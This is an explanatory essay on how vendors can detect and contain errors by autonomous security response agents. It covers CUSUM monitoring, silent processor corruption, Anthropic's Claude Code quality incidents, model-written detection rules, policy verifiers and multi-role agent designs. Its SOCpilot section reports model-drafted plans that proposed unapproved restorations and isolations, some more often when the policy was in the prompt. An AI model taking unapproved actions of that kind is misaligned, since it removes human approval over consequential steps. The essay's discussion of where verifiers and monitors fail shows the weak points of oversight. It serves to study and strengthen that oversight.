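Wrongful isolations produce complaints, but each hospital sees too few to recognise a change. Suppose a vendor serves 200 hospitals and each has one wrongful isolation every 100 weeks. If the error rate doubles, each hospital will have one every 50 weeks, and nobody there will notice. If all the hospitals report to the vendor, it will see the average rise from two reports a week to four.

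Weekly counts vary by chance, so the vendor needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. One common rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess over an allowed number:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of reports in week t, k is the weekly allowance, and S starts at zero. The rule raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit h. Weeks with fewer than k reports lower S, but never below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise in reports.

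For counts of rare events, the usual allowance lies between the normal rate λ₀ and the higher rate λ₁ that the vendor wants to detect:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a rise from two reports a week to four, this gives 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9, which the vendor can round to 3. With a limit of 5, a run might go as follows, if the error rate doubles after week 4:

| Week | Reports | Calculation | Running total |
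|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 3 | 5 (alarm) |

No single week here is unusual, since five or more reports arrive in about one week out of 19 even at the normal rate. The CUSUM detects the change because it adds up the small excesses across weeks.

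If the reports are independent, these settings give a false alarm about once every three and a half years and detect a doubling after about five weeks on average. A simpler rule that raises an alarm at seven reports in one week has a similar rate of false alarms but takes nine weeks to detect the doubling. A higher limit makes either rule slower but reduces false alarms. The vendor can apply the same calculation to audit findings or missed planted cases.

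The calculation depends on people continuing to report errors. If hospital staff get used to reconnecting servers and stop telling the vendor, the count can stay flat while errors double. A CUSUM also detects only changes, so it will miss an agent that has made too many errors since its first day, because the vendor will have taken that rate as normal.

After an alarm, the vendor still has to find what the reports have in common. It can group them by script, account type or software version, but it may have thousands of groups to compare. If each of 10,000 script names has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious by accident, about ten will. The vendor also needs detailed logs, but hospitals have good reason not to share logs that name patients and staff.

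AI companies face this obstacle too. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's report on faults that intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to investigate.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

Operators of large data centres have dealt with scattered errors for years. A slightly defective processor can pass the factory's tests, then occasionally produce a wrong result without crashing or recording an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *SiliFuzz* (2021) explains that it is often more dangerous than a crash, because most server software can tolerate crashes but not unnoticed corruption.

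Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported the problem at Google, which calls faulty processor cores (the calculating units in a processor) "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, describes how Google discovered them. One of its data-analysis systems began to give wrong answers after engineers changed a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use certain rare instructions more often, and a few servers carried out those instructions wrongly. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines and has devoted many decades of engineers' time to them.

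The post also covers a case from Facebook, now Meta, in which files went missing from a database. Engineers logged every step on every machine and traced the losses to one computer, whose own health records were clean. The fault came and went until they ran the program as a single sequence of steps. Core 59 then consistently calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156, although it got the power of 52 right. The engineers later cut the test program from 430,000 lines to 60.

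Such faults are common in large fleets. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips silently miscalculate. Meta (2025) gives about the same rate. A typical faulty processor at Google produced one wrong result per 1,200 hours of checking. For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the machines with defective chips:

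| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine began work | 12% |
| Tests on machines already in use | 29% |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software services | 10% |

Meta (2022) describes something close to planted cases. Short tests with known answers run alongside a machine's normal work, and longer tests run when the machine is out of service, on average every 180 days. Both kinds of test found 70% of the faults, but the short tests took 15 days and the long tests took about six months. Another 23% of the faults appeared only in the long tests, and the remaining 7% only after many repetitions of the short ones. A security team might likewise need both frequent planted alerts and occasional deep audits.

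Pooled records helped even more. Meta's 2025 account describes a system that searches software errors from across the fleet for clusters on one core, without running any tests. It outperformed the testing methods by 41%. Google uses a similar rule, which might flag a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's system crashes over 30 days, with at least five crashes in three or more different places in the code. The crashes must occur in different places because repeated crashes in one place more likely indicate a software bug. In over 70% of cases, further tests confirmed that the suspected core silently miscalculated.

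The newest data come from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs used to train language models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment found only 25% of the faults, and another 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

In one ByteDance training job, such a fault resembled ordinary variation. Engineers started the job ten times from the same saved point. The model's errors jumped suddenly in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs at different steps. To locate a bad GPU, the team's system gives two groups of GPUs identical data and compares their outputs, which should match bit for bit. The system has resolved 40 incidents. Without such a system, finding a bad GPU takes more labour and computing as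 the fault gets rarer. If the fault occurs in 1 case out of 10,000, the search takes about as much computing as training three complete models.

Comparing outputs exposes a faulty GPU because healthy GPUs must produce the same result for the same multiplication. The method would not work on a response agent's verdicts, because two healthy agents can disagree about an alert when the case is close, and they can also agree and both be wrong.

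The sources of the errors differ too. A data centre can remove a bad chip and keep the good ones, but every hospital's agent may run on the same model. There would then be no faulty copy to remove, so the vendor would have to look for the kind of alert that causes errors. Faulty chips also crash, which helped Google find almost half of its defective machines, whereas an agent that wrongly closes an alert keeps working normally.

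Even with exact answers available, Google misses some errors. David Bacon of Google writes that the company's Spanner database detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week, and that for each error it catches, some others go undetected.

### Whether agents' errors have accumulated unnoticed

No public report appears to describe a security response agent whose wrong decisions accumulated unnoticed. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because autonomous response agents are new, customers seldom publish their security failures, and people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

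The closest documented case is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. On 4 March 2026, the company reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the software to keep clearing reasoning at every later step, so the agent lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the agent's code worse.

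Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. The faults in 2025 had also looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

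Anthropic says users' reports helped it find and fix the problems, especially reports with specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Programmers could send such reports because they saw the agent forget things and repeat itself. A hospital would have nothing comparable to send if its agent wrongly closed an alert.

The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic measured the damage only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt. For any change that might make the agent less capable, it also plans a longer waiting period and a gradual rollout.

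## Can an agent's decisions be made as testable as an update?

Planted cases, audits and running totals can reveal mistakes an agent is already making. A vendor can also leave the agent less to decide by moving some of the judgement into a form that engineers can test beforehand, such as rules that a model writes in advance or an ordinary program that checks the agent's proposed actions. Alternatively, models with separate roles can examine each verdict, or several runs can vote on it.

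### Rules that a model writes in advance

The vendor could ask a model to write a rule for scripts that copy patient documents in bulk, weeks before the hospital's script runs, instead of having an agent judge the script at 2:10 on a Sunday morning. The model might write a different rule each time, but that stops mattering once engineers choose one version. They can test that version, release it in stages and correct every copy at once, as with any other content update.

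Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already works this way. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe its system for writing rules that recognise web requests exploiting a known vulnerability. In 2025, more than 15 times as many high-severity vulnerabilities became public as an internal team could write rules for. RuleForge has a model write five candidate rules for each vulnerability it selects and revise each one up to five times. Candidates go through five checks:

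1. The rule must correctly classify at least eight of ten requests that a model has invented, seven malicious and three harmless.
2. A model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks, or to match something that merely tends to accompany the vulnerability.
3. The rule runs on a sample of up to five billion records of real web traffic, where it should match between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
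4. More than 70% of those addresses must already be known as malicious.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

The team tested the second check by generating rules for 50 vulnerabilities with and without it. Adding the check and feeding its criticisms back to the model produced as many good rules as before, with 67% fewer false positives. The check is still a weak filter by itself, because the model scores a good rule higher than a bad one about 75% of the time. Engineers therefore read every rule that passes the automated checks, and AWS limits how many vulnerabilities it processes to avoid overwhelming them.

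RuleForge normally starts from a structured template that includes examples of malicious requests. When the team instead gave it ten descriptions in ordinary prose, it wrote eight rules, and reviewers considered four of them usable.

Other studies also found that models write valid rules more easily than good ones. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) reports that every rule from a template-based system had valid syntax, which only guarantees that a rule will load. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues had 27 open models write rules for Snort, a program that monitors network traffic. Up to 90% of the rules from the largest models had valid syntax, but ten practitioners and researchers who reviewed a sample judged only 37.5% of it correct and fit to deploy. One rule watched port 22 for a service that runs on port 2222. The panel was small, and current models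 would probably do better because the ones tested are old.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' rules on logs from attacks that Microsoft had staged on its own systems. Each task is worth up to 1 point, with 0.65 for the rule and the rest for the research behind it. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.637 points and earned about 57% of the points available for the rule. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but 0.282 for cloud attacks, which require a rule to connect events from several logs. A later Microsoft post, also called *CTI-REALM*, adds Claude Mythos Preview and reports a top score of 0.685. It still recommends human review before anyone deploys the rules.

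Test results for these rules have the same gaps as results for rules that people write. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) reports that one set of rules detected 30 of 50 attacks in a test program with artificial logs, but only 15 of the 50 in a real log-search system. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Sublime Security tests model-written email rules on past messages. A tester can find false positives by checking what a rule flagged, but missed attacks are harder to count because the tester has to know about attacks that nothing flagged. The researchers note that people very rarely count missed attacks in practice.

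The main loss is context. Many vendors and security teams write rules in the Sigma format, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains that such a rule evaluates each log record without using information from earlier ones. It can't look up the contractor's ticket. Engineers can add an exclusion for the archiving script after the first false positive, but the study finds that exclusions accumulate in rule collections and persist. An attacker who gives a script an excluded name may get past the rule.

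A playbook, a fixed procedure with branches, can recover some of this context. For the hospital's alert, it might look for an approved change ticket that names the script and close the alert if it finds one. Otherwise it would check for connections to outside addresses, then either isolate the server or wake an analyst. A playbook with six yes-or-no checks has at most 64 paths, so engineers can test them all. But if the contractor wrote only "new archiving job, details by email" on the ticket, the playbook would find no script name and continue as though the ticket didn't exist. An agent could interpret the note.

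### Checking proposed actions against written policy

An action verifier leaves the investigation to the agent and controls only what happens afterwards. In the most detailed test of one, *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues used 200 real incidents from the security operations centre of a financial institution. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted two response plans per incident, one with the policy written into the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. The models could choose from five actions:

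| Action | Policy |
|---|---|
| Collect forensic evidence | Must come before restoring a computer |
| Isolate a computer | Needs approval; mandatory after one clear sign that an attacker controls the computer remotely |
| Reset administrator passwords | No rule |
| Block an outside address | No rule |
| Restore a computer | Needs approval |

The study gives the example of a plan with a single step, restoring a computer. This would return the computer to service but could destroy the traces of the attack. The verifier handles the plan as follows:

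1. It finds that no evidence collection comes before the restoration, so it inserts that step and records a violation of the ordering rule.
2. It finds no approval for the restoration, so it removes that step and records a second violation.
3. It passes on a plan that contains only the evidence collection.

The same plan always gets the same treatment, and running the verifier on its own output changes nothing.

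The ordering rule applied to none of the 800 plans, and all the violations were missing approvals. The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and changed 56% of the plans.

Putting the policy in the prompt was much less reliable. With the policy text, the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47%, while the share of Claude's rose from 36% to 87%. The study doesn't establish why, but naming the restricted actions may have made Claude more likely to propose them. A vendor can't assume that a model will follow a policy just because it's in the prompt.

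When the team repeated the whole test three times, the totals barely changed, although individual plans may have. In each rerun, the verifier changed 54.9% to 56.1% of the plans and removed 35 isolations and 422 to 435 restorations.

None of the removed actions matched a step that the institution's analysts had taken in the same incident, but this is limited evidence that the removals were correct. The analysts had recorded no restorations in these incidents, so removing every restoration could not conflict with their work. The team also had no access to the approval logs and inferred approvals from the analysts' recorded tasks, so some of the removed actions may have been approved without the records showing it.

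SOCpilot's results show that a plan can follow the policy and still be poor. The models left out password resets, which the analysts had carried out 515 times, and the verifier never added one because no rule required it. SOCpilot tested proposals and executed none of them, so its results don't show whether the corrected plans would have stopped an attack.

A rule that a person at the hospital must approve the isolation of a file server would prevent Sunday's wrongful isolation, however the agent reached its decision. A vendor can test that rule without testing the agent. But like other approval rules, it doesn't help when the agent dismisses a real theft. Requiring the agent to act on certain signs of attack can cover some of these cases, but somebody has to write those signs down first, so the requirement is another detection rule.

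The approval rule also delays the agent's correct actions. SOCpilot's verifier can hold an unapproved action for an analyst instead of removing it, so the analyst doesn't have to think of it again, but the server stays connected until somebody responds.

### Separate roles that argue before closing an alert

Wrongful closures are the main target of AIDA, the agent that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one ordinary program:

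- The Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary looks for errors and gaps in the verdict. It can read the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
- The Judge either makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

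In one of the team's examples, a user's email account had seven logins in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, so a mail program might have been reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

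AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts in the team's main test, or 3.1%, while each of the five earlier designs missed at least 40.4%. It raised 12 false alarms. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 with GPT-4.1, compared with $0.016 to $0.107 for the earlier designs. AIDA would cost an organisation with 10,000 alerts a day roughly $1,100 daily.

The low miss rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Two common kinds of scanning produced 220 of the attack alerts, and AIDA missed three of those. It missed four of the other five attack alerts. On a second simulated network with different attacks, it missed 1 of 20, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

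To find out which roles helped, the team removed them in turn and ran each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| Roles | Missed attacks | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

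Only the Judge made a statistically clear difference. Without it, the Adversary made the final decision, and false alarms rose from one to nine. The test showed no clear benefit from the Adversary.

The argument between the roles also did not reduce missed attacks. All three roles together missed as many as the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. The large fall in missed attacks therefore probably came from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and tell it to try other searches when the first ones return little. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missed attacks might get most of the benefit from the Strategist alone.

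*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) combines separate agent roles with something closer to a playbook. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven procedures with set criteria, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. Other agents gather the evidence, and the system escalates the alert if any procedure calls for it. The system had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but it typically took 152 seconds per alert rather than 45.

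Dividing the work makes some parts of an agent easier to test. Ordinary code controls the order of AIDA's steps and the number of searches, so engineers can test both like any other program. They can also give the Judge a thousand stored cases with missing evidence and count how often it closes them. But the result is only an error rate for the model they tested. With the same instructions, one small open model matched GPT-4.1's overall score on the 300 alerts, while another missed about nine attacks in ten.

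Separate roles can also make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. In the one attack that AIDA missed on the second network, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's scan. The search returned nothing beyond the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close the alert.

### Letting several runs vote

A simpler design runs the same agent several times on each alert and takes the majority verdict. If each of three runs is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

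3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the cases where exactly two runs are wrong, and the second covers those where all three are. Voting helps when p is below one half and does harm when it is above:

| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.997% |

The relevant p is the error rate on a particular alert, not the agent's average across alerts. Two agents can each be wrong 20% of the time for different reasons. One has a 20% chance of error each time it runs on any alert, so a majority vote of 15 runs cuts its error rate to 0.4%. The other is always right on 80% of alerts and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstands one kind of script. Voting doesn't reduce its error rate, however many times the hospital runs it.

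In alert triage, the majority-vote design described earlier missed about as many attacks as a single investigation of the same kind, even though it used 28,002 tokens per alert.

A majority is also an odd standard for closing an alert, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. The hospital could instead close an alert only if all three runs agree that it is harmless. If each run independently misses an attack 40% of the time, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time. But if each run raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless alerts, almost 6% of harmless alerts will now reach an analyst.

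Voting makes verdicts more repeatable, so a tester needs fewer reruns of each alert to learn what the agent usually does. It doesn't show how the agent will handle alerts outside the test. If the system reports only the winning verdict, a vote of eight to seven looks the same as a unanimous one. Storing the vote count preserves the difference and adds almost no overhead.

### When the fixed part is wrong everywhere

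The strongest objection to verifiers and playbooks is that they bring back the shared failure that varied agents might have avoided. If 200 hospitals use the same verifier, one error in its policy file can affect all of them on the same night. For example, a new version might look for approvals in the wrong field and block every isolation. If an attacker struck all 200 that night, none of their agents could respond. CrowdStrike's validator was also a shared, deterministic check, and it approved the faulty rules in July 2024.

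Supporters of such checks can reply that a verifier is small enough to test far more thoroughly than an agent. A count of SOCpilot's cases supports this. Its five actions can form 326 plans if each action appears at most once, counting different orders separately and including the empty plan. Each of two actions may or may not have approval, and the sign of remote control may or may not be present, which gives 326 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,608 cases. A computer could run them all in seconds, but no comparable list exists for a language model that reads free text.

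Even running every case doesn't show whether the policy is right. SOCpilot's policy at first had no rule requiring approval for isolation. An audit of the 200 incidents showed that it was missing, and the team added it after a manual review. Before that, the verifier could have applied its rules perfectly in every test and still let unapproved isolations through.

Rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. The study describes the verifier as adding mandatory actions first and removing unapproved ones last. If an attacker clearly controlled a computer but nobody had approved its isolation, the verifier would apparently add the isolation and then remove it. An exhaustive test would include this case, but an engineer would have to notice the wrong result or write a separate test to check that every such computer ends up isolated.

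Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical as the policy grows. The team tried a larger version with 14 actions, which allow about 237 billion plans. Many ordering rules concern only two actions, so testers could cover the 182 ordered pairs instead, but this could miss cases where one repair triggers another. In one of the team's checks, the verifier made three repairs in a chain.

The reply is most convincing for a verifier that can only block or hold actions. If it wrongly blocks everything, the hospitals fall back on their analysts, who will soon see the rejected proposals. If it wrongly allows everything, the agents' errors get through as they would have without it. This second failure is harder to notice, and it is more dangerous if hospitals gave their agents wider permissions because they trusted the verifier.

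A verifier that inserts actions can do more damage. If its mandatory rule wrongly matched a common maintenance command as an attacker's, the verifier could isolate servers in all 200 hospitals even though no agent had proposed isolating them. A shipped playbook or detection rule carries the same risk, and no laboratory can list all its possible inputs, which include every customer's files, programs and logs. Vendors therefore need to release these components in stages, like any other content update, even after they pass every test.
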